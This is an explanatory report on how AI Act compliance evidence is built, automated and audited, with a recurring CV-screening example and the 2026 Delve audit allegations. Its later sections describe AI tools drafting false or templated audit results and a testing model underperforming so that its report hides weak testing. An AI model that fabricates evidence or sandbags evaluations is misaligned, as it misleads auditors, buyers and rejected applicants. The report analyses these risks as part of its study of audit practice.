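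The conditions for reopening require the supplier to make a new decision when the tool's use changes, as it did when the large new customer signed up. Otherwise the old signature would appear to cover many more wrongful rejections. The expiry date deals with slower changes, such as competitors adopting better techniques. Article 9 requires regular review but doesn't set an interval, so a provider without an expiry date could put the review off for years.

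Companies have a reason to leave dissent out of the record, since a claimant could use it in court, and Article 9 doesn't expressly require them to include it. If they do leave it out, whoever renews the acceptance a year later won't know that the head of testing doubted the figure for reviewers.

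## How are risks tied to controls, and controls to proof?

The acceptance record for the CV tool gives "75 errors in 1,500 test CVs" as evidence. Anyone who doubts that figure has to find the test report, check which model version it covers, and know whom to ask. Traceability makes this possible. It is an unbroken chain of links from a legal requirement to a risk, a control, a test and a stored result, with a named person responsible.

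Recital 71 of the AI Act, which Punzi and colleagues quote, treats records of a system's development and performance as essential for traceability. The Act doesn't prescribe a format for the links, though, and *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) makes the same complaint about other rules on automated decisions. For the CV tool, the supplier could use a spreadsheet with rows like these:

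| Legal requirement | Risk | Control | Test | Stored result | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9: reduce risks through design | Tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants with career gaps | Retrain the model | Score 1,500 CVs from qualified applicants with gaps | 75 errors; signed report naming the model version | Head of testing |
| AI Act, Article 14: let people oversee the tool | The same | Recruiter must open every low-scoring CV with a gap | Plant wrongly scored CVs among real ones | Reviewers caught half at one employer and a tenth at another; signed report of both trials | Head of product |

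The supplier reads a row from left to right when it plans its work, and from right to left when a test fails. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give the example of a credit tool with a selection ratio of 0.65, below its threshold of 0.80. The row links that result back to the control (reweighting the training data by group), then to the risk of gender discrimination, and finally to the company's objective and policy on fair lending. Anyone who sees the failed test can therefore see which control did not work and which approvals relied on it.

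The last column should name one person, because each member of a team can assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends checking that a chart assigns roles for every activity in the system's life. It also recommends tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has altered them.

### A security product with 30 risks

Clone Systems, a security company in Cyprus, built a chain like this for a whole product. The product watches customers' computers for signs of attack, and a language model selects responses to the alerts. The company was preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices. The law's duties to report incidents and exploited weaknesses began in September 2026, and its main requirements apply from December 2027.

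*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes work that six engineers began in October 2025. The team first decided what counted as the product, leaving out customers' operating systems, for example. It then listed the components, ran five scanning tools and gathered existing records. For each piece of evidence, the team stored the date, the owner, the tool that produced it, and a hash of the item tested (a short code that changes if the item changes).

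The team's software divides the law into 42 objectives. The team identified 30 risks and tied them to 27 of these objectives, 65 controls and 25 policies, which made 1,775 links when the product's components were included. In most of the gaps it found, a control was working but nobody had approved the policy or filed the evidence.

The team addressed the 27 objectives, which is weaker than showing that the product meets them. Koutidis and colleagues say that matching controls to objectives demonstrates preparedness but doesn't guarantee conformity. No outside auditor had reviewed the file, and three of the five authors work for Clone Systems.

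They follow two threads from start to finish:

| Link | Login security | Autonomous remediation |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The interface that controls the product | The language model that responds to attacks |
| Risk | Weak or broken login checks (high) | Unexpected behaviour by the AI (critical) |
| Controls | Secure login settings; a compulsory second proof of identity | Ten controls specific to AI, plus approval of privileged actions, monitoring and change tracking |
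| Policies | Passwords | Risk management, change management and information security |
| Legal objective | Protect against unauthorised access | Minimise negative impact |
| Proof | Exported settings, login records, screenshots | AI decision logs, human approval records, a kill-switch test report, a rollback playbook |

Login security is easier to prove because the product either requires a second proof of identity or it doesn't. The exported settings show the rule that applies to every login until somebody changes the settings, and the login records show whether the rule worked in practice. Screenshots add little because each one shows only one screen at one moment.

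For a language model that responds to alerts, the proof has to come from what the model has done and from tests of the ways to stop it, because no setting can show that it will respond sensibly to the next alert. Suppose it mistakes a nightly backup for an attack and disconnects a customer's server. The decision log should help explain why, the approval record should show who agreed, and the kill-switch test should show whether an operator could have stopped it. The rollback playbook is weaker evidence because it shows only that someone wrote down how to undo the model's actions, not that anyone has ever reconnected a server that way. Approval records have the same weakness as a hiring manager's clicks, since an operator can approve an action without thinking about it.

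Only four of the 30 risks concerned AI and autonomous operation, but they needed 14 controls, as many as any other area. Koutidis and colleagues conclude that using a language model in this role unavoidably adds a burden. That seems right, although the count of 14 depends on the list of controls they started from, and they don't expect their figures to apply to other products.

The team also used the chain to rehearse its response to an invented weakness that attackers were already exploiting. It traced the weakness to the affected component, controls and legal objective, and drafted the notification well within the law's 24-hour limit for an early warning. But it also found that only one person had an account on the reporting portal, there was no template for telling customers, and nobody had written down how to get legal approval. Any of these gaps could make a company miss the deadline,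 even with all 1,775 links in order.

### What crosswalks save

A company that answers to several frameworks can avoid building a separate chain for each by using a crosswalk, a table that matches the items in one framework to those in another. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, divided the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework into 154 obligations for road-traffic systems and merged them into 12 controls. One risk register, for example, can serve all three frameworks. By their count, a company would need 37 documents if it handled the frameworks separately but needs only 20 with the merged version, or 46% fewer.

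Across the four invented traffic systems, the reduction in documents ranged from 25% to 50%. The 46% reduction, from 37 documents to 20, depends on a starting list that the researchers compiled themselves. With a stricter list of 33, it falls to 39%. No auditor has yet tried to work from the 20 documents, so the reduction in practice could be smaller.

A crosswalk usually contains less information than it appears to. In NIST's guide to making these tables, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) explain that a basic crosswalk records only that two items are related. The items may be equivalent, one may contain the other, or they may overlap. Users still have to read both texts to find out which, so the table saves them only "a little time". The guide offers more precise labels, such as "equal", "subset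 of" and "intersects with".

Bias testing shows why the label matters. All three frameworks cover bias, so a basic crosswalk might put them in one row, but they call for different records:

| Framework | What the supplier must do | Suitable record |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Examine the tool's data for biases and correct them | A study of the training and test data, with the changes made |
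| ISO/IEC 42001, impact assessment | Assess effects on individuals, groups and society | A written assessment of what the tool could do to applicants |
| NIST framework, Measure 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias and document the results | Test results, with the method and the groups compared |

Suppose the CV tool's supplier has a single report showing a selection ratio of 0.85 between women and men. The report meets much of the NIST item. It doesn't meet Article 10, because it doesn't show whether the training data contained enough successful applicants with career gaps. An ISO auditor would still need an account of how a wrongful rejection would affect the applicant. The supplier could instead have a thoughtful impact assessment but no test results.

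Published crosswalks differ in which items they match. NIST's own table matches Measure 2.11, on bias, only to ISO's items on assessing impacts. Butt and colleagues match bias to ISO's item on data quality instead, and they include Measure 2.10, which is about privacy. Either ISO item is defensible, but including the privacy item looks like a mistake. Their catalogue also cites controls numbered up to A.18 in an annex that ends at A.10.

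Their software nevertheless reported complete traceability, with no broken links. It checked whether every entry led to another entry, not whether the entries were correct. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that complete traceability doesn't show whether experts would agree with the matches.

They have a good test for deciding when one document is enough. The same record, produced once, must satisfy an assessor who asks about either clause. If it wouldn't, the company can keep the merged control and attach two records to it. For bias, the CV tool's supplier would attach three.

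Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, warns against a more serious mistake: treating an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a particular system complies with the AI Act. Dhiman favours a shared set of controls and evidence but would record the risk level under each framework separately. Otherwise a company that measured a low risk might forget that its system is still legally high-risk.

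### Proof of design and proof of operation

A company needs to prove both that a control's design is sound and that the control operated effectively, and even the right record may prove only one of these. The design is sound if the control would reduce the risk when people follow it. The control operated effectively if it did reduce the risk over a given period. Human review of low-scoring CVs, for example, needs separate proof of its design and its operation.

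As evidence of the design, the employer can produce a written procedure, which should state which applications a recruiter must read, what to look for, how long to spend and who can overrule the score. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, also calls for a test plan with a sampling method, a target accuracy rate and an acceptable margin of error. Reviewers should have suitable training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to challenge decisions.

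An assessor can find some flaws in a control's design just by reading the procedure. If the procedure gives one recruiter two working days to read 600 CVs at three minutes each, the recruiter can't finish in time, because the work would take 30 hours.

Proof that human review is operating usually starts with the override rate, the share of scores that reviewers overrule. The ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. In 2019 it already wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI and couldn't show that they had really assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

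A low override rate can show that reviewers are missing mistakes, but a higher rate doesn't prove that they are catching them. Suppose the tool gives 1,000 low scores and a separate check suggests that 50 are mistakes. If reviewers overrule ten scores, they have caught at most ten of the 50 mistakes, or 20%. If they overrule 50, they may have caught anywhere from none to all of the mistakes, depending on which scores they overruled.

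The employer should also calculate the rate for low-scoring candidates separately, because managers may only glance at them, as in the ICO's traffic-light case. An overall rate of 8% could come entirely from candidates with middling scores.

Seeded errors, such as the wrongly scored CVs that the supplier planted in its trials, give better proof. The ICO lists a similar option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. The supplier's acceptance record requires a new decision if the rate falls below 20%. The observed rate is above that threshold, but the trial is too small to rule out a true rate below it. The employer should also plant some correctly scored CVs, because a reviewer who overruled every score would catch all the planted errors.

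### Where the chain breaks

A control with no risk attached often comes from a template. Clone Systems took 55 of its controls from a standard list of 132, and a less careful team might have adopted all 132. Suppose the CV software stops managers from rejecting more than ten applicants at once, but nobody recorded why. The supplier can't tell whether ten is the right number, and a developer who wants faster software may remove the limit. A risk can also lack an adequate control. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that many employers either hadn't completed an impact assessment before using candidates' data or had produced one without adequate measures against the risks.

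Another common mistake is to close a risk with a policy alone. Someone writes that managers must review every score, then marks the entry as complete. Koutidis and colleagues advise small security companies to approve policies and collect evidence before adding new controls, because the controls usually exist already. That is reasonable for a login system that already requires a second code, but it would be bad advice for the employer in the traffic-light case, where the training was already in place and made little difference. The supplier could avoid this by keeping each risk open until its row contains a test result.

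Companies also credit one control against many risks, though it needs a separate test for each. Recruiters who catch 30% of the errors about career gaps may miss nearly all the errors about foreign degrees, because they don't know the universities. Suppose the tool wrongly marks down 60 qualified applicants with foreign degrees each year. If the supplier uses the 30% figure for this risk too, it will report that 42 people still lose out. If recruiters catch only 5% of these errors, the true figure is 57.

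Proof can be out of date even if it is recent. Koutidis and colleagues point out that a list of software components from a release the company no longer maintains is out of date, no matter when the list was made. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) recommends updating the evidence when the provider retrains the model or when its data sources, processing or operating conditions change. The provider should decide in advance which changes require a new evaluation. A bias test from last month is out of date if the supplier retrained the CV tool last week. The figures for human review can become out of date even if the model never changes, for example when the employer replaces its recruiters.

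Finally, the link between a control and its proof breaks when an organisation relies on a supplier's unverified statement. An employer that copies "independently tested for bias" from a brochure into its own file has recorded the claim but not the test result. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that organisations using AI don't rely solely on their providers' audits, and to ask whether vendors must support a claimed fix with evidence. The employer should at least get the test report, check that it covers the version it uses, and compare the results with its own selection rates. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that a few employers regularly reviewed their outcomes and made sure that developers had tested for fairness, but many hadn't fully assessed whether their processing was fair.

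Suppliers rely on employers' statements too. In the CV tool's file, the supplier counts on recruiters to catch some of the errors, but in a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals that the ICO cites, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The supplier's row on human review is wrong for customers who do this. Butt and colleagues suggest making one party responsible for producing each record and the other for accepting it, with a contract to cover the exchange.

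The responsible party can also change even if the software stays the same. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a recruitment agency that put its own name on the CV tool would become its provider. It would then need the whole chain of risks, controls and proof, including the results of tests it had not run itself.

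## Can software write the evidence?

Somebody has to fill in the CV tool's table of risks, controls and test results, and update it whenever the supplier retrains the model. Vendors offer to automate this work, which can mean three different things. A program can record what happens while a model is trained or used, such as the 75 errors in 1,500 test CVs. It can use existing records to draft text, such as the paragraph of the technical documentation that reports those errors. Or it can produce the finding itself, for example that a control worked or that the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor can recalculate an error rate fairly easily, but has much more trouble checking a judgement produced by software instead of a person.

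### Recording evidence during training

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues built a tool that records evidence while a model is being trained. They started from OSCAL (the Open Security Controls Assessment Language), a format NIST developed for cybersecurity. OSCAL stores controls, test plans and results as structured files that programs can read and compare. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, requires OSCAL.

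OSCAL had no standard fields for things like a fairness metric or the reason for a threshold, so the team added 16 properties. They fall into four groups:

| What the properties record | Number | Possible entries for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| The check: metric, comparison, threshold, severity, and whether it concerns the data, the model or the system | 5 | Wrongful rejections of applicants with career gaps; at most 100 a year; high severity; system |
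| When and how to run it: stage, method, period covered, and what happens after a failure | 4 | After each training run; automated; stop if it fails |
| Why it exists: the risk, its treatment, the policy and the objective | 4 | Career-gap risk; retraining; the supplier's policy and objective on fair hiring |
| Why the limit is defensible: acceptance criterion, justification and consultation | 3 | The board's limit, its reasons, and notes of the meeting with the carers' charity |

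The last group exists because Article 9 requires a judgement on each residual risk, and a number alone doesn't show why someone considered the risk acceptable. The software can store the reason and show an auditor that the field is filled in, but it can't assess whether the reason is sound.

The tool has three layers. In the policy layer, a compliance officer writes the checks into an OSCAL file and keeps it next to the model's code, with a history of every change. Some checks examine the data before training and others examine the finished model.

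The evidence layer runs alongside the training script. After the developer adds a couple of commands, seven probes record which functions the script called, hashes of the data and the model, the software components, the computing environment, the hardware use, the carbon emissions and whether the checks ran.

The enforcement layer calculates each metric and compares it with the threshold. A failed check goes into a log, triggers a warning or stops the training, depending on the setting. It also creates a risk entry and a task for somebody to fix it.

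The file includes a hash of the model, so an auditor can notice if the provider passes off last month's bias test as a test of this week's version. But a hash shows only that the data haven't changed, and the data may still contain too few people with career gaps. The tool also stores its records on the provider's own computers, so a provider could train ten versions and hand over only the best run.

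### Five checks on a credit model

The team tried the tool on a public set of 1,000 German loan records, which they used to train a simple credit-scoring model. They ran three checks on the data and two on the model:

| Examined | Check | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Size of the smaller outcome class relative to the larger | 0.429 | Minimum 0.20 | Pass |
| Data | Ratio of outcome rates by gender | 0.818 | Minimum 0.80 | Pass |
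| Data | Ratio of outcome rates by age | 0.286 | Minimum 0.50 | Fail |
| Model | Accuracy | 0.795 | Minimum 0.70 | Pass |
| Model | Difference in outcome rates by gender | 0.012 | Maximum 0.10 | Pass |

The failed age check means one age group's rate was less than a third of another's. With the strictest setting, training would have stopped there. The software opened a risk entry with the metric, the result and the limit, and added a task to fix the problem.

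To reduce the gender difference, the team reweighted the training data. Each record gets the weight

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

where P(g) is the share of borrowers in that gender group, P(y) is the share with that outcome, and P(g, y) is the share with both. Suppose 30% of borrowers are women and 70% of all borrowers repay. If gender made no difference, women who repay would be 21% of the records. If they are only 18%, each of their records gets a weight of 0.21 / 0.18, or about 1.17, and counts for slightly more in training. After reweighting, the model's outcome rates for men and women differed by 1.2 percentage points.

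The age problem remained because the team had reweighted only for gender and left age for a later round. The finished model passed both of its checks, but neither covered age, so someone who read only those results would not see the problem.

The paper's results table lists the gender check on the data as passed at 0.818, but its text gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787. That is below the limit of 0.80, so on those figures the check should have failed.

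The calculation may also have used the wrong outcome. The four-fifths rule compares how often each group gets the favourable result, but the dataset labels 700 of its 1,000 borrowers as good credit risks, so rates of around 30% look like the share labelled *bad*. If 35.16% of women and 27.68% of men were bad risks, then 64.84% and 72.32% were good ones, and the ratio is 0.90, which passes comfortably. One check on one dataset could therefore give 0.818, 0.787 or 0.90, depending on how somebody set it up, and an auditor who received only the word "pass" would have no reason to ask about the setup.

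The choice of metric also matters. The gap between 35.16% and 27.68% is about 7.5 percentage points, which would already have met the 10-point limit the team applied after training. The team doesn't report the gap for a model trained without reweighting, so readers can't tell from the 1.2 points how much the reweighting helped.

People also choose the thresholds. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite the American four-fifths rule for the gender limit, but they give no source for the much looser limit on age. If the compliance officer had typed 0.25 instead of 0.50, the age check would have passed and the software would have produced an equally tidy record. The file's history would show whether somebody lowered a limit after a bad result, but not whether the limit was too loose from the start.

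The tool covers the AI Act's technical requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, but not the provider's organisational duties, such as its quality management system. Monitoring after release would need separate software. The team's only other test was on a program that identifies organs and bones in body scans, so they haven't shown that the method works for language models. Cilla Ugarte also founded Venturalítica, the company that develops the tool, which the paper discloses. The code is public, so others can repeat the credit test.

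For the CV tool, software like this could reliably measure the model's 5% error rate after every training run. But a training script can't measure how many errors recruiters catch, so the supplier would still have to run its trials at employers.

### Drafting and checking the documents

A language model can turn test reports and risk registers into readable documentation in minutes. Some of its mistakes, such as a figure that appears in no record, will be easy to find, but omissions are harder to spot. Suppose the CV tool's supplier asks a model to summarise the career-gap risk, and the model writes that recruiters caught half the planted errors in a trial. That is true of one employer, but at the other they caught a tenth, and that result led the head of testing to object to the release. A manager could check every number in the summary against the files, find them all correct, and still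 miss the omission.

Other tools give the writer more structure. *TechOps* (2025) offers open-source templates for documenting data, models and applications, designed so that software can help fill them in. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) evaluates TERE4AI, a tool that uses a system's documentation to turn the Act's general duties into specific requirements for that system. This could save a small company a lot of legal reading, but if the documentation omits a use of the system, the requirements may omit it too.

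The most detailed test is *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025). People wrote the documents and the AI tools looked for gaps in them, although the paper's subtitle refers to "drafting". The study therefore measures how well software reviews a draft and doesn't show how many errors software would make if it wrote a risk assessment itself.

The researchers turned Annex IV and three articles of an earlier version of the Act into 65 questions, such as whether the documentation includes instructions for users. They then used tutorials published by IBM to draft documentation for two prototype systems, one for approving credit and one for predicting medical costs. They found that about half the required information was missing and noted which items were absent.

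They compared three tools. Two simply gave the draft and a question to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, language models from OpenAI. The third, DoXpert, first found the paragraphs most relevant to the question and told GPT-4 to answer from those alone, or admit that it couldn't. The published percentages work out to these counts for the two drafts together:

| Tool | Missing items it found, out of 67 | Items it wrongly reported as missing, out of 63 |
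|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 58 | 30 |
| DoXpert | 48 | 4 |

GPT-3.5 was unsuitable for this purpose. Neither draft mentioned a risk management system, but when GPT-3.5 was asked about one for the credit system, it replied that the documentation "adequately addresses this question" and cited, among other things, the algorithm's reliability.

Sovrano and colleagues prefer DoXpert, which was right 82% to 83% of the time, against 69% to 71% for GPT-4. Their preference is reasonable if both kinds of mistake are equally serious, but a missed gap is probably worse than a false alarm. A false alarm sends somebody to look for a paragraph that is already there, while an undetected gap may reach the regulator. GPT-4 overlooked 9 missing items and DoXpert overlooked 19, so a cautious provider might have preferred GPT-4 despite its false alarms.

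The researchers next used DoXpert to fill the gaps, which roughly doubled the length of both documents, and asked three legal experts to answer the same 65 questions. DoXpert agreed with the majority of the experts on 97% of the questions for the credit system and 85% for the medical system. A program that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 94% and 82%. DoXpert found five of the 16 gaps that the experts still saw in the two documents. This slightly understates its ability to find gaps, because the researchers had already fixed most of the ones it could find. But a provider that had used the tool would be in the same position, and might take its final "yes" as a sign that nothing was missing.

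The experts also disagreed with each other on 22% of the questions for one system and 32% for the other. So there isn't always a correct answer to score a tool against, and an official could still reject a file that passed the provider's software check and its lawyer's review.

The GPT models in the study date from June 2023, and current models are far more capable, so these error rates are a poor guide to what a provider would get today. But most of the questions are about whether the document contains something, and a better model wouldn't fix that problem. DoXpert correctly reported that the credit draft had no assessment of human oversight. After the researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight, DoXpert answered "yes". The system was a prototype built from tutorials, so presumably no loan officers were overseeing it before or after the edit.

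*AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that assess compliance with the AI Act, deliberately uses this gap. Its test material is technical documentation that a language model wrote to match a short description of an AI system and a "compliance profile". The prompt requires consistent numbers that can "be plausibly combined", so that a model trained on a lot of data also uses a lot of computing power. A provider could use much the same prompt to get a convincing file on tests it never ran. Consistent figures used to be some evidence that somebody had done the work, because inventing them took effort. They are now much weaker evidence unless they can be traced to a stored result.

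### The Delve allegations

Software can properly produce some findings. Once a person has chosen the metric and the limit, for example, software can report that 0.286 is below 0.50 without human help. But to conclude that a control operated effectively, someone has to decide what to test, examine the evidence and judge the exceptions. A 2026 dispute over an American start-up concerned whether anyone had done this before the conclusions were written.

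The start-up, Delve, sold software that was meant to use AI to get companies through security audits quickly. It soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). One of its main products helped customers get a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Large companies often ask for one before they buy software. The "Type II" version covers whether the controls worked over a period of time. SOC 2 reports concern security in general, not the risks of AI systems.

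In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's customers received an anonymous email saying that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public. In March 2026, an anonymous customer writing as deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, published an analysis of the files. It alleges that:

- 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software, and almost all shared the same grammatical mistakes.
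- All 259 Type II reports gave the same test results, including four controls that the auditor "could not" test at any of the companies.
- Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions although the customer hadn't yet described its business or signed anything.
- Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and marked training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither.

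Delve denied wrongdoing. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says it doesn't issue audit reports. By its account, it collects evidence, gives auditors access to it and provides a draft report for customers to edit, and licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve says overlapping text is a normal result of standard controls and the minutes are templates for customers to change.

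The most striking number is the 493 copies of one sentence, but they are fairly weak evidence of fraud. Many companies buy the same security products and describe them in words their software supplied. A template would explain the copies, including their grammatical mistakes.

The identical test results are harder to explain, because results should depend on what happened at each company. All 259 reports state that a control on changes to key staff couldn't be tested because no significant changes had occurred. If each company had a 99% chance of getting through its three-month audit period without such a change, the chance that all 259 did would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. With a 95% chance for each company, the combined chance would be less than one in 500,000. The reports also list cybersecurity insurance as a control, but the result they give for it is about security incidents, even though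 an auditor could have checked the insurance by asking to see the policy.

Even this doesn't prove that anyone issued a false report, because the leaked files were drafts. An honest auditor could have replaced every ready-made result after doing the tests. deepdelver alleges that the audit firms signed the drafts without real checks, while Delve says the firms tested the controls. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers could settle the matter. Still, a draft that already contains "no exceptions noted" is a bad starting point for an independent auditor, because the favourable result stays in the report unless the auditor removes it.

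### What Delve confirmed and what remained disputed

Delve changed its practices over the following weeks. In a second post, it again denied faking evidence but offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests (attempts by hired experts to break into a system), and promised to label its templates more clearly. Kaushik, the chief executive, then apologised to customers for the inconvenience. He wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced that Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows".

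He also blamed the affair on a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, and called the posts a mix of fabricated claims and selected screenshots. According to a timeline by Infinity Compliance, Delve confirmed on 4 April that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it.

| Point in dispute | What Delve confirmed by early April 2026 | What its statements left disputed |
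|---|---|---|
| The leak | A spreadsheet linking to draft audit reports became public | Whether the person who released it was a whistleblower or an attacker |
| The reports | Delve provided drafts, using templates | Whether auditors tested the controls before signing |
| The evidence | Customers received pre-written minutes, policies and risk assessments | Whether Delve passed these off as records of real events |
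| The auditors | Delve was removing some firms from its network | What those firms had done wrong |

None of the changes is an admission of fraud, and a company might make all of them just to keep its customers. But removing audit firms is hard to reconcile with the company's first response, which described its auditors as established firms that other platforms also used. The alleged cyberattack, if it happened, would explain how the drafts leaked but not why they contained the same results.

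Recording, drafting and concluding can go wrong together. Delve's software answered about 70% of a security questionnaire that deepdelver's company had received from a potential customer. Kaushik cites this as proof that the AI worked. In deepdelver's account, the software took its answers from standard policies that the company had adopted but not put into practice, so it reported a 200-hour penetration test that nobody had done. If that is right, the software drafted answers as intended, and the more questions it answered from those policies, the more false answers the customer received. deepdelver admits that the company noticed and kept quiet to win the deal. The admission makes the account somewhat more credible, although deepdelver remains anonymous and is clearly angry with Delve.

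A Delve customer could still have had good security. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) argues that the company's controls existed independently of Delve and that the doubt was over whether anyone had verified them properly. But Scape's own customers had presumably wanted a report so that they wouldn't have to take its word for it. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several other Delve clients moved to rival platforms. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certificates may be the ones facing liability if the certificates turn out to be flawed. An employer that relies on an automated report when buying a CV tool could be in that position.

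### Models that test models

According to deepdelver, Delve's product contained almost no AI and relied on templates. A capable model could instead write 259 different reports, each with its own invented test results, and a search for repeated sentences would find nothing. Auditors would have to ask for the test data and logs behind each result, or repeat some of the tests.

Providers could also let one model design and run the tests on another. The testing model might do poor work without its report showing this. For example, it could find few errors in a CV tool because it had barely tested it, and the provider would record a low error rate.

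The supplier can guard against this by planting wrongly scored CVs, as it does to check its recruiters. Someone other than the testing model has to choose these CVs and keep the answers from it.

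## How does an auditor test what the file says?

The CV tool's supplier writes in its file that human reviewers correct the tool's errors. Its own trials only partly support this, because recruiters caught half the planted errors at one employer and a tenth at another. An employer thinking of buying the tool would want somebody other than the supplier to check. Outside checks take four main forms, and a false claim could survive any of them:

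| Form | Who does it | Result | How a false claim could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification audit | A certification body, which the supplier normally pays | A certificate that the supplier's management meets a standard | The auditor checks that a review procedure exists but reads no rejected CVs |
| Assurance engagement | An accounting or other assurance firm | A formal opinion on a particular claim | The supplier picks a claim that is easy to support |
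| Technical evaluation | Specialist testers | Measurements of the model | The testers examine the model without the recruiters who use it |
| Regulator's inspection | A public authority | Advice, orders or a penalty | The authority never gets round to this supplier |

"Human reviewers correct the tool's errors" is too vague to test, since it would be true even if they had corrected only one. An auditor needs a more specific claim, such as "Between January and June, recruiters caught at least half of the wrongly low scores that the tool gave to qualified applicants with career gaps." Suppose this claim is false and they caught only a tenth.

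### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor could examine the claim under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits or reviews of past financial information. The standard has two levels of assurance, which the accountants' body ICAEW explains in *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively, such as "In our opinion, recruiters caught at least half of the errors." For limited assurance, the auditor gathers less evidence and states the conclusion negatively, such as "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that recruiters caught fewer than half." Reasonable assurance is still not a guarantee, because some risk of a wrong conclusion always remains.

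An auditor can honestly write the second sentence after much less checking than the first requires, and will notice less as a result. A buyer could easily take the two sentences to mean the same thing.

The techniques can be the same at both levels of assurance. TaxGuru, describing an Indian standard for sustainability reports, lists inquiry, inspection, observation, confirmation, recalculation, re-performance and analytical procedures, and says the auditor uses professional judgement to choose among them. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "limited" which techniques the auditor used.

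Some internal-audit standards also allow limited assurance when the auditor had limited access to evidence, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). This could reward a company for withholding evidence, because it would still get an opinion and many readers wouldn't notice that the opinion was the weaker kind.

### Testing the claim about reviewers

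The cheapest technique is inquiry, which means asking people. A recruiter may admit that she only glances at low scores, which would cast doubt on the claim within an hour. But recruiters and managers have a reason to describe the procedure as it should work, and they can't know how many errors they missed. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American association of audit firms, says in guidance on financial controls that inquiry of management alone is not sufficient.

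Inspection means examining documents and records. According to the same guidance, a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that a review worked, so an auditor who finds signatures on all 500 review forms has learned very little. The auditor should look at which scores the reviewers questioned, how they followed up and what they concluded. Empty notes and pages open for four seconds would be strong evidence against the claim. The auditor should also check the list the reviewers worked from, because even a careful reviewer couldn't have helped low-scoring applicants whom the software left off it.

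Observation means watching the recruiters at work, which could show that they don't have enough time to follow the procedure. It is less likely to expose careless reviewing, because people take more care when an auditor is watching.

Confirmation means getting an answer directly from an outsider. The supplier's auditor could write to a sample of employers, chosen from the full customer list, and ask whether anyone reads the low-scoring CVs. The survey that the ICO cited found that some employers automate rejections entirely, so some replies might well contradict the supplier. Rejected applicants could confirm their qualifications but wouldn't know whether anyone had read their CVs.

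Re-performance, which means doing the work again, is the best test of this claim. The auditor gives experienced recruiters a sample of the rejected CVs and hides the scores and earlier decisions. Suppose the tool gave wrongly low scores to 100 qualified applicants with career gaps, and employers rejected about 1,000 applicants with gaps. About 50 of those 1,000 were qualified if reviewers caught half the errors, and about 90 if they caught a tenth. In a sample of 200, the auditor would expect about 10 qualified people if reviewers caught half the errors and 18 if they caught a tenth, so finding 18 would be strong evidence against the claim. In a sample of 40, the expected numbers are two and about four, which are too close to tell apart.

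The new recruiters might share the old ones' dislike of career gaps and overlook the same people. The auditor can avoid this problem by planting errors without telling the reviewers.

The auditor also has to draw the sample from all the rejections. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that collected readings from 3,413 public internet addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because their readings might have been incomplete, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. Nobody had tampered with them, but each might cover only part of what was there. An export of rejected applications that stops at 10,000 rows would have the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the reading finished, what population it came from, and what the company left out and why.

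### What AI adds

A CV tool may change between one test and the next, so an auditor who repeats a test may get a different result. The auditor should compare the hashes and settings of the tested model and the one in use, since a product can keep its name and version number while loading fewer of its safety rules.

If the auditor reuses the supplier's 1,500 test CVs, a good result may show only that the supplier tuned the tool to them. The auditor needs CVs that the supplier has never seen, and will need new ones next year if the supplier keeps the old ones.

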